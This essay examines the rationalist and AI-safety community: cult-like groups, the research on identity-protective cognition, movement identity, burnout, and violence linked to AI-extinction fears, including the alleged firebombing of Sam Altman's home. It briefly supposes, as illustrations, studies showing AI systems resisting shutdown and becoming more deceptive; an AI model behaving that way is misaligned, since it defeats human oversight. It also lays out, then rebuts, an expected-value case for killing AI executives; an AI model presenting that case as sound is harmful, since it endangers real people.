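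The belief that AI may soon kill everyone can make a career as a nurse or novelist seem pointless, yet most people lack the skills to work on AI safety. Some therefore attach themselves to any project that promises to help, or spend years trying to fix the depression or procrastination that they think is keeping them from saving the world. Brent Dill, who led a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve great things once he stopped being depressed. By their reasoning, almost any sacrifice for his recovery was worthwhile.

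In this account, concern about AI doesn't create a high-control group by itself, but it gives such a group an unusually powerful reason to demand more of its members. A revolutionary party can use the prospect of revolution to justify its demands in the same way.

The best part of Brennan's explanation contrasts how members of different groups spent their days. Members of the healthier groups learned to drive, wrote programs or published papers, while members of the worst ones had tense conversations, some lasting ten hours, about psychology and each other. One conversation was about whether eating the last chip meant that someone intended to let down their comrades. Someone with a wrong theory about a friend's hidden motives gets no correction as clear as a program failing to run.

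The causation could also run the other way, since a group that is falling apart has more reason to talk about itself. Brennan interviewed only ten people associated with the groups, including their own former partners and the father of their child's best friend. Brennan also admits that their claims about the Zizians, who have no former members, are speculative.

Location may also have played a part. *Client and Audience Cults in America* (Bainbridge and Stark, 1980) found that the Pacific and Mountain regions ranked very high for cults long before LessWrong existed. Brennan mentions other Bay Area groups that became obsessed with how the mind works, and has suggested elsewhere that rationalism attracts people who distrust authority and enjoy secret knowledge. If so, some of these people would have joined strange groups without ever hearing of AI risk.

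Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to distrust long chains of reasoning that end in hurting someone or in the claim that only one thing matters. They also want the community to be honest about how few people will get jobs in AI safety. When someone joins a worrying group, Brennan recommends staying in touch without making the person defend it. Members of Leverage got tired of justifying themselves at parties, so they went to fewer and became more isolated. Brennan also recommends "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold even when someone has a good argument for breaking them. Yudkowsky had defended such rules in 2008, so people who ignored them were not simply following the founding text.

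### What a few groups can show

One of Brennan's interviewees thought rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. This is hard to check, because journalists rarely write about ordinary dysfunction, such as bullying at an accounting firm. Sociological research on new religions has a similar bias. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society says that researchers concentrated on the largest and most controversial groups and left most of the small ones unstudied.

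Even the killings are weak evidence about the average rationalist. Suppose, for illustration, that the community has had 5,000 members over ten years. The four killings that investigators link to the Zizians, not counting the deaths of two members, would then give a rate of 8 per 100,000 people a year, slightly above the American homicide rate of about 6. If we counted 50,000 readers instead, the rate would be 0.8. All four killings involve the same small group, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones.

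A few cases can still show what is possible. Leverage showed that clever people trained to spot bias can end up believing they are fighting demons. The cases also give people a good reason to look carefully at a group house before moving in. To show that the community produces more such groups than it should, a critic would need to compare it with other communities of young, idealistic people who move to expensive cities and live together.

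### People who drop the label

While critics have been describing effective altruism as a faith, some of its members have stopped using its name. One effective altruist describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify with the movement and now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". Local and university groups have adopted neutral names. In 2025, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which used to compare many causes, decided to focus on AI.

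The same writer illustrates the change with a partly fictionalised retreat where three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan. Before 2023, the writer would have expected about 70 percent to be. Sociologists of religion think demanding habits such as a special diet help a group by putting off people who aren't committed. A group that no longer expects such habits is easier to join and less like a sect.

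Religious movements often become less demanding over time. Pitchford and colleagues explain that members who gain wealth and status tend to want a less demanding faith and have enough influence to get one. Many people in AI safety now have well-paid jobs and meetings with government officials, and talk less about giving money away. One effective altruist worries that the persona they adopt to gain influence will become who they are. Another fears that they will keep putting off using their influence against extinction because there is always more to gain. Longtime members of comfortable churches make similar complaints, but so do longtime members of political parties.

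If people can drop the label and keep the concern, the concern may not have depended on belonging to the movement. But they may also have dropped the label because it hurt them professionally after FTX, while keeping the same friends, funders and beliefs. We would learn more from whether their friends and funders have changed than from what they call themselves.

Newcomers are better evidence, because they had no membership to hide. The audience at the broader AI safety conference, who also worried about war and inequality, seem never to have shared effective altruism's worldview. The writer has also met several graduates of a popular introductory course on AI safety who appeared not to know that anyone was worried about extinction. This counts against the comparison with religion, since a religion would normally teach its converts what it believes about the end of the world.

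Someone who stops calling herself an "effective altruist" may become just as attached to being an "AI safety person". The new label also commits her to a particular answer to the question of how to do the most good, while the old one committed her only to asking it.

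## What identity does to judgement and to action

A label such as "AI safety person" does little harm unless it changes how the person who uses it thinks. Graham believed that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that is part of their identity, but he based this on what he had seen on web forums. Psychologists who tested a similar claim on thousands of Americans found an effect, though a smaller one than the most famous experiment suggested. Identity is also useful, because a movement without one may struggle to get people to turn up.

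### The gun-control experiment

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence by whether it supports the standing of one's group. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains it by people's incentives. An ordinary citizen's mistake about climate change doesn't harm her, because her vote and her shopping hardly affect the climate. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust and perhaps some work. It therefore makes sense for her to believe what they believe, although everyone suffers if the whole country reasons this way. Kahan and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is rare, because few factual questions become symbols of loyalty. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, for example.

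The rival explanation is that people disagree because they are bad at understanding science. To compare the two, the researchers tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults in 2013, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They then showed each person a table of invented results. Some people saw results about a skin cream, and others saw results about cities that had banned concealed handguns. One version of the gun table looked like this:

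| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and 84 percent of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better. Many people instead notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the ban made crime worse. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

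59 percent of participants answered incorrectly. On the skin cream question, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. On the gun question, numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited their side. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their politics than when it contradicted their politics. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers check the obvious answer carefully when they dislike it and accept it when they don't.

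If Kahan and colleagues were right, that would be bad news for the rationalist community. Many of its members are very good with numbers and hope that training in reasoning will protect them from bias. Instead, they might just become better at defending what their friends already think.

### The replications

Most attempts to repeat the result have not fully succeeded. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites one independent team that replicated it in Australia, six studies that failed to replicate it, and three with mixed results. It counts Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, but other researchers call it a failed replication. In *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated*, Kahan and Peters replied that one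 of the other failed studies had too little statistical power and that their own replication had worked.

Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough of the American population. They used the original numbers and covered health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation as well as guns. More numerate people did better whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On guns, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, compared with only 2 points for the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference could have been chance.

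Two other studies suggest something similar. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) gave 1,500 Americans tables about skin cream and covid, including lockdowns, masks and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to read them correctly, even though the parties were fighting over covid policy at the time. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) tested 1,000 adults on guns and skin cream. More numerate people showed no extra bias towards their political side, but they did towards the opinion they had given beforehand. Accuracy was 75 percent higher when the researchers drew the numbers as shaded lines instead of printing them in a table. So people get many of these problems wrong because fractions are hard, whatever their loyalties.

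It would therefore be unwise to tell clever people who worry about AI that their cleverness makes them more partisan. But the replications don't show that these people are unbiased. In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and this advantage was no larger or smaller for people who were good with numbers.

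### Loyalty or prior belief

Even the smaller effect may not come from loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that changing whether a study's conclusion suits a reader's politics can also change whether it fits what she already believes. People can reasonably trust a study less when it contradicts what they already know.

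Suppose a study reports that AI systems resist being switched off. One reader is already 90 percent sure that they do, and another thinks the chance is only 10 percent. Neither cares what her friends think. Both start by giving the study an 80 percent chance of being sound, and assume that an unsound study is equally likely to report either result. After seeing the result, the first reader should think the study is sound with probability

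(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.82,

or about 88 percent. For the second reader, the same calculation gives 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44 percent. An observer who saw her dismiss as probably worthless a study that the other reader trusted might accuse one of them of tribalism, but both have reasoned correctly.

By the same arithmetic, the sceptic's estimate that AI systems resist being switched off should still rise from 10 percent to 50 percent. Different starting points can explain why two people trust a study to different degrees, but under these assumptions they can't explain why someone would ignore it or become more confident of the opposite.

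Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tried to separate the effect of party from that of prior belief. The two overlap, but a poll they cite found that 53 percent of conservative Republicans thought human activity contributed at least somewhat to global warming. They asked Americans to judge arguments about climate change, giving some unlimited time and making others answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. Extra time brought people's judgements closer to what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers took those beliefs into account, extra time did not widen the gap between Republicans and Democrats, as would be expected if people used reasoning to defend their party.

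Prior beliefs can distort how people read data even when politics isn't involved. One of Maguire and colleagues' tables compared how often covid and flu patients had a dry cough. In one version of the table the cough was more common with covid, and in another it wasn't. Averaged across the two versions, about 86 percent of participants answered that it was more common with covid.

Kahan answers this objection by arguing that someone's wish to agree with her group may have caused her prior beliefs, so loyalty can influence her judgement even when she seems to be relying only on what she already thinks. A newcomer to AI safety might absorb a high p(doom) from her housemates and then, quite logically, judge every new paper by it. A ten-minute experiment can't rule this out. Researchers would have to start following people before they joined the group.

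After Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for prior beliefs, people were still about 8 points more accurate when the correct answer favoured their own side. Part of that gap could reflect beliefs that the study's questions didn't capture. An effect of this size is worth worrying about on a hard problem, but it is much too small to support Graham's claim that people can never argue fruitfully about something that is part of their identity.

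The effect could be larger for people with more at stake. These experiments use political party as a stand-in for identity. Kahan, writing on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, doubts that many people define themselves by their ideological group, and treats their politics as a rough sign of which groups they do belong to. An AI campaigner whose salary, friends and home depend on the cause has a much stronger tie to it than the average Democrat has to gun control.

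There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on people who worry about AI. Researchers could easily run one. They could ask campaigners and AI enthusiasts whether they expect a training method to make AI systems more or less deceptive, and how many of their close friends share their view, then show them a table of results. Until someone does this, anyone who says that AI-risk believers can't read evidence impartially is extrapolating from studies of American voters.

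### What a movement gains from identity

According to Kahan and colleagues, being wrong about a public question does a person little harm, because one person's opinion makes almost no difference. Protests are hard to organise for the same reason. If one more person in the street won't change a government's policy on superintelligence, someone who weighs only the practical advantages and disadvantages will stay at home and hope that others go. Someone who sees herself as part of the movement has another reason to go, since staying at home would let down her friends and conflict with her idea of who she is.

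In a 2008 meta-analysis, the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 effects from earlier studies of why people join collective action such as strikes, petitions and demonstrations. They looked at three predictors: a sense that the group suffers an injustice, a belief that acting together will work (efficacy), and identification with the group. The correlation with collective action was about 0.38 for identity, 0.35 for injustice and 0.34 for efficacy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Identity on its own therefore accounts for about 14 percent of the differences between people in collective action.

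Identity predicted action about as well as a sense of injustice or confidence in the group did. In the model that van Zomeren and colleagues proposed, identifying with a group also makes people feel its injustices more keenly and gives them more confidence in what it can do. Politicised identities predicted action better than mere membership of a category. A woman who calls herself a feminist, for example, is more likely to march for women's rights than one who doesn't.

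These figures may not apply as well to AI. Many of the studies measured whether people intended to act, and intending to act is easier than acting. Most of them also concerned groups with a grievance, such as workers or ethnic minorities, whose members already know who belongs to the group and who has wronged them. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people who build AI, so campaigners have no existing group to appeal to.

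Friends also affect whether people act. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join the 1964 Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Applicants who went were more likely than those who withdrew to have close ties to other volunteers. Both groups believed in the cause, so belief alone doesn't explain who went. The friendships that may make someone overconfident about AI are also the ones most likely to get her to a protest.

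Signing an open letter doesn't require friends or an identity, and tens of thousands of people did it in 2023. A protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026 drew far fewer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes the protesters as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white.

The article argues that the field is too small and inward-looking to get what it wants. For years, its members favoured long blog posts and closed-door meetings with policymakers over public campaigning. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, conducted about two years earlier, insularity was one of the main complaints. Meanwhile, a network of pro-AI political committees had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks AI safety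 can't match that power unless it allies with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

In effect, this is a proposal to use identities that people already have. A mother who objects to a data centre behind her child's school can act as a mother, and a translator who fears for her job can act as a trade unionist. Neither has to become an "AI safety person", move to Berkeley or state a p(doom). A movement built this way might recruit more people while making fewer of them dependent on the belief that AI will kill everyone.

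The commentator Anton Leicht thinks such a movement would drop the one concern that ought to be central. Crowds may rally for a moratorium on data centres, which may not be good policy. He counts expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation among the field's main assets, and fears that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will shape the legislation.

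Leicht's worry is reasonable, because people who join to protect their jobs may leave once those jobs are safe. But the article mentions a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, so campaigners who talk only about existential risk start with very few allies. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have accepted part of this argument. After years of treating mass persuasion as a distraction, they met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest.

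### Whether the concern divides Americans by party

If worry about AI became a mark of one political party, members of the other would have a reason to reject it before hearing the arguments. This happened with climate change. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. A decade later, the gap between the parties was more than 30 percentage points.

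General concern about AI had not divided along party lines by 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. They differed more on regulation. About 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, a gap that may partly reflect which party held the presidency.

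Transformer also cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than that of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But a net score can hide a party split, and ICE is far more unpopular with Democrats than with Republicans. Neither the Pew question nor the NBC one was about extinction, so they don't show whether that fear divides the parties.

Public supporters of a halt have also come from both sides of US politics. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

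That could change quickly. Sanders is one of the best-known left-wing politicians in America, and a campaign against billionaires fits his politics better than it fits Bannon's party. If Kahan and colleagues are right about how facts become symbols, who delivers the message may matter more than how it is worded. A broad coalition would need visible Republicans regardless of the quality of their arguments.

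### Dismissing the risk as an identity

People can also build an identity on rejecting the concern. A 2026 opinion column from Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, describes "doomer" as an identity that its holders have proudly reclaimed from their critics. It then rejects "doomerism" on behalf of another identity, arguing that any monotheist, and certainly any Christian, must view it with dismay because no evil god exists or can exist, even if people try to build one.

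The column settles a factual question by group membership. It treats the feared machine as an evil god, which faith rules out, so its readers needn't ask whether developers can control what they build. But Christianity doesn't require this conclusion. Steven Croft, the former Bishop of Oxford, takes the risks seriously, and a dangerous computer program would not contradict the creeds. The column does raise one political objection that deserves an answer, which is that people who demand control over AI are asking everyone else to trust them with that control.

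Such identities can also be secular. Supporters of effective accelerationism often put "e/acc" after their names on social media, so others can see if they change their minds and drop the label. A commentator whose reputation depends on never falling for AI hype is in a similar position. The column and these examples show that some people define themselves by dismissing the risk, but no survey seems to have measured how common this is among those who dismiss it.

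If loyalty to a group distorts judgement about AI risk, it probably does so both among those who fear the risk and among those who dismiss it. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found no support for the popular idea that conservatives are especially prone to unreflective or motivated thinking. A critic who uses identity-protective cognition to explain away the believers' views should therefore first check whether it also explains the views of his own side.

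### The cost to the person

Someone whose work, friends and self-worth all depend on preventing extinction could suffer from fear of the danger, and a setback in any part of her life may also spread to the others.

No study seems to have measured anxiety or burnout among people who worry about AI existential risk and compared them with similar people who don't. The nearest evidence comes from other causes. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a climate change survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 59 percent were very or extremely worried, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. So fear of a global catastrophe can affect people who have never joined a movement.

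Joining a movement may even help protect anxious people from depression. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and found that one form of climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression, but less strongly among students who took part in collective action. A single survey can't show that activism protected anyone, because students who were already depressed may have lacked the energy to take part.

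But activists also burn out. Burnout usually means exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling that one's work achieves nothing. When Paul Gorski interviewed 30 American racial justice activists who had experienced it, they blamed both the strain of the cause and conflict with fellow activists. Someone who lives with her colleagues can't get away from that conflict by going home.

The way a person is attached to the cause seems to matter more than how much she cares about it. The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes harmonious passion, which people choose freely and can fit in with the rest of their lives, from obsessive passion, which they feel unable to control, often because their self-esteem depends on it. In studies of volunteers, he and his colleagues found that obsessive passion was associated with rumination and neglect of their own health, while harmonious passion was associated with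 greater satisfaction. The civil servant who worries about AI but would be delighted to be wrong seems closer to harmonious passion.

Research also gives limited support to the advice to keep several strands in one's identity. In 1987, Patricia Linville reported that students who saw themselves as having many distinct sides suffered less depression and illness after stressful events. But when Eshkol Rafaeli-Mor and Jennifer Steinberg reviewed about 70 studies in 2002, they found only mixed support for this effect.

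AI risk may be harder on people than most causes, because the work has no natural stopping point. A nurse can finish a shift and know which patients she helped, but someone who believes that everyone's life depends on AI safety research can always tell herself that one more hour might matter, and she may never find out whether any of her work helped.

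## Whether the commitment leads to violence

Someone who believes that everyone's life depends on stopping AI might conclude that hurting someone to stop it is justified. A possible example came in April 2026, when police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, over a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the prosecution's account of what he did and why remains an allegation.

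### The attack on Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) is an FBI agent's sworn statement in the federal case, made three days after the attack. It alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and say he was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

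According to Villalobos, he wrote in the first part that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example" to show he was sincere. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself.

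Moreno-Gama had also published six long posts online between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes one called "A Eulogy for Man". In it, he argues that when an advanced civilisation meets a less advanced one, the weaker side often suffers conquest and genocide, so it makes no sense to build something more advanced than ourselves. He then asks whether people should lie back and let this happen, and ends by telling readers to follow "the spirit of these archetypes", the Warrior and the Martyr. He describes the Warrior as willing to kill for his ideas as well as die for them. The argument against building something more advanced than ourselves is a common reason for taking AI risk seriously, and a reader can accept it without accepting what he says about warriors.

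He had little connection to organised campaigning. He joined the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages in that time. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI says he had no other involvement. Anyone can join the server, so his messages are better evidence of his interests than of PauseAI's influence on him.

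Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. They will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). State prosecutors accuse him of trying to murder Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Those charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to Newsday (2026).

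Diamond Ward, the public defender for the suspect in the attack at Sam Altman's home, says he had been advocating peaceful measures against AI and was in a mental health crisis. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* reports that she called the case a "property crime, at best", while the FBI's acting head in San Francisco said the attack was planned. Planning doesn't rule out a mental health crisis, because people with serious delusions can still book hotels and buy kerosene. The police have also considered whether he had help, and *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes their search for a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack.

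On 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the defence wasn't pursuing diversion for the moment, and that the defendant was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

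Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car outside the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco*. Transformer reports that the two had no known connection to Moreno-Gama and that police released them while the investigation continued. The shooting shouldn't count as a second attack by people who fear AI unless there is evidence that these two did.

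### Sam Kirchner

An earlier case involved someone much closer to the centre of a campaign. Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, a small group whose members block the entrances of AI companies' offices. In November 2025 the group said he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said that he had renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI expelled him and told the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, and Kirchner disappeared from his home.

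This shows what his colleagues feared, but it doesn't show that he planned an attack. It weakens the argument that only strangers on the edge of the movement cause alarm. It also shows that the group acted against its own founder before anyone at an AI company got hurt.

### The argument that the belief licenses violence

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a hostile opinion piece about the attack on Altman's home, accepts that the campaign groups sincerely condemned it. But it says they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". It asks what moral framework would limit people to opinion articles and speeches if the threat really is extinction.

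Simple arithmetic strengthens the argument. If AI is likely to kill all eight billion or so people alive, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their total effect on everyone's wellbeing, should then be willing to kill one executive to achieve it. She should prefer petitions if they work, but campaigners have been petitioning since 2023, and the companies have since built far more capable systems. So a believer who still rejects violence seems either inconsistent or less worried than she claims.

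On this argument, the belief implies violence however politely people express it, which goes further than Amodei's complaint about extreme demands. Critics can also cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, where he said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was writing about how states should enforce an international agreement, and most people who want the police to use force don't think they may use it themselves. But he thinks the stakes can justify killing, so he can't answer the critics by saying that violence is always wrong.

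### Four replies

Campaigners often reply that violence wouldn't stop AI, because OpenAI would replace a dead chief executive within days and its rivals in America and China would carry on. This disputes the premise that violence would reduce the danger, which Dossier never states. It is a good reply to the attack on Altman's home, but it depends on how the industry looks today. It would fail if one irreplaceable inventor were about to finish building a dangerous AI.

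Violence may also make things worse by discrediting the cause. If it does, the same expected-value calculation counts against it, because an attack that raises the chance of extinction by one in a million causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. High stakes give a utilitarian a strong reason to find out whether violence would help or harm, but she can't determine which from the stakes alone.

The evidence mostly favours peaceful methods. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. However, those were mass campaigns to topple governments or gain territory, which are quite different from an attack by one man with a firebomb. Transformer reported that people in AI were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders seemed thrilled.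 But people who enjoy an attack on a billionaire won't necessarily support a treaty on superintelligence, and the politicians who would have to sign one are unlikely to approve of the attack.

A deeper reply is that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. Someone who holds this view can believe in a 90 percent risk of extinction and still think murder is forbidden. Dossier says most people in AI safety are utilitarians, but a Catholic or a Kantian can also worry about extinction from AI.

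Many philosophers think moral limits on violence give way when enough lives are at stake, and few people condemn the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. But those officers could see what he was doing. Someone who attacks an AI executive relies on a forecast, and sincere people have often been wrong about the end of the world. A person who killed in 1968 to prevent the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted would have acted on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. A rule against murder protects everyone from people who are certain but mistaken, and those who follow it don't have to work out whether they are mistaken themselves.

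A rule against killing answers the argument itself, and a utilitarian can accept it too, because a world where people act on their own private forecasts of doom would be extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky defended rules of this kind in 2008, long before the attack, although Dossier claims that no prominent figure has addressed the problem. Defenders of the rule should admit that it would give the wrong answer in a rare case where the killer was right and the killing would have worked.

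The campaign groups' condemnations show what those groups want, but Dossier is right that they don't refute an argument about what the groups' beliefs imply. The condemnations still matter, because an angry newcomer learns from them that nobody will admire him for violence. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

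The critics' argument also applies to far more people than they intend. By Dossier's logic, anyone who agrees with Marc Andreessen that slowing AI amounts to murder should be willing to attack regulators. That may seem absurd because we don't expect people with alarming beliefs about large numbers of deaths to kill anyone, and they almost never do.

### Identity fusion

Since so few people follow the argument to its violent conclusion, something besides logic must distinguish those who do. Many psychologists look at how a person is attached to a group. In 2009 William Swann and colleagues introduced the term "identity fusion" for a feeling of oneness with a group, and later researchers extended it to leaders and causes. Unlike an ordinary member, who may see herself as interchangeable with other members, a fused person keeps a strong sense of her individual self but experiences a threat to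 the group as a threat to herself.

In the simplest measure of fusion, people choose from a set of pictures showing a small circle marked as the self and a large one marked as the group. The pictures range from one where the circles are completely separate to one where the small circle is entirely inside the large one, and researchers class people who choose that last picture as fused. In a later questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with seven statements, such as "I am one with my country". Researchers ask separately whether people would fight or die for the group.

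In a 2010 study, Swann and colleagues asked Spaniards to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill five of their compatriots. About three quarters of those who were fused with Spain said they would jump in front of it to save them, compared with about a quarter of the others. That is a big difference, but the scenario was hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by saying they would jump.

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues studied people who had taken real risks, surveying 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011. Some had fought on the front line and others had provided support. Nearly all were fused with both their families and their battalions. When they had to choose the group they were most fused with, 45 percent of the fighters picked their battalion over their family, compared with 28 percent of those in support roles. Whitehouse thinks that going through terrible experiences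 together produces this bond. If so, the fusion may be as much a result of the fighting as a cause of it.

Fusion can also lead to kindness. Americans who were more strongly fused with their country gave more help to victims of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in part because they saw the victims as family. Most people who feel at one with a country or a religion never attack anybody. The scale may identify a group with a higher risk of violence, but almost no one in that group would commit any.

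Nobody seems to have given the scale to people who worry about AI. Moreno-Gama's alleged wish to prove his sincerity sounds like fusion with a cause, but someone seeking fame or in a psychotic episode could have written the same sentence.

### What else could explain an attack

If belief in extinction caused violence by itself, we would expect attacks from many of the people with the highest p(doom), but most of them respond by writing papers and going on podcasts. If identity fusion were the main cause, the danger would come from the most devoted people, including some whose p(doom) is fairly low. If isolation were the main cause, it would come from believers without friends or colleagues who could talk them out of a plan. If a personal crisis were the main cause, we would expect a sudden change in behaviour, whatever the person believed.

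Moreno-Gama's case fits isolation and crisis better than a movement pushing a member into violence. He had barely any contact with PauseAI, and his parents say he had recently begun to have mental health problems. PauseAI has warned that people without peaceful outlets may act alone and without support. This is plausible, although PauseAI has an interest in saying so because it supports the case for campaigning. Kirchner wasn't isolated in this way. He had founded a group and saw its members regularly, but Stop AI described his behaviour as volatile and erratic, which suggests a crisis.

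Research on terrorism suggests this pattern is common among people who act alone. In a 2015 study, Emily Corner and Paul Gill found evidence of mental illness in about 32 percent of 119 lone attackers, compared with about 3 percent of terrorists who belonged to groups. Journalists and courts look harder for illness in someone who acted alone, so part of that gap may come from differences in what was recorded. The great majority of people with a mental illness are never violent.

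A crisis may explain why a young man became dangerous without explaining why he chose an AI company. If the allegations are true, warnings about extinction probably affected his choice of target. People who give such warnings should therefore be careful how they talk about named individuals. But they shouldn't have to keep quiet about a danger because someone unwell might hear of it, just as doctors didn't have to stop discussing covid because a few people attacked phone masts over it.

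### Violence in other causes

Opposition to abortion is a good test of whether an extreme belief leads to extreme acts. Gallup polling finds that about one in eight American adults, or more than 30 million people, think abortion should be illegal in all circumstances. Many of them believe that clinics are already killing hundreds of thousands of innocent human beings every year, whereas extinction is a future risk. By Dossier's reasoning, they should be at war. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, counted 11 murders, 42 bombings and 200 arsons between 1977 and 2022. That is terrible for the people who worked in the clinics, but it comes to less than one murder over 45 years for every million people who hold the belief today.

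Radical animal rights and environmental activists have mostly attacked property. An FBI official told Congress in 2004 that they had committed more than 1,100 crimes in the United States since 1976 and caused about $110 million in damage. Many of them think farms and laboratories torture billions of animals, yet they have generally avoided killing people.

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI because activists also describe it as a threat to civilisation. The British writer John Lanchester said in 2007 that it was strange they hadn't turned to terrorism, given how much they thought was at stake. The Swedish author Andreas Malm discussed the same question in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), which criticises the movement as too peaceful and argues for sabotage. Transformer also compares AI with climate change, and questions whether talk of existential risk reliably radicalises people.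 It gives no figures, but disruptive climate protesters have mostly blocked roads and thrown soup at the glass in front of paintings.

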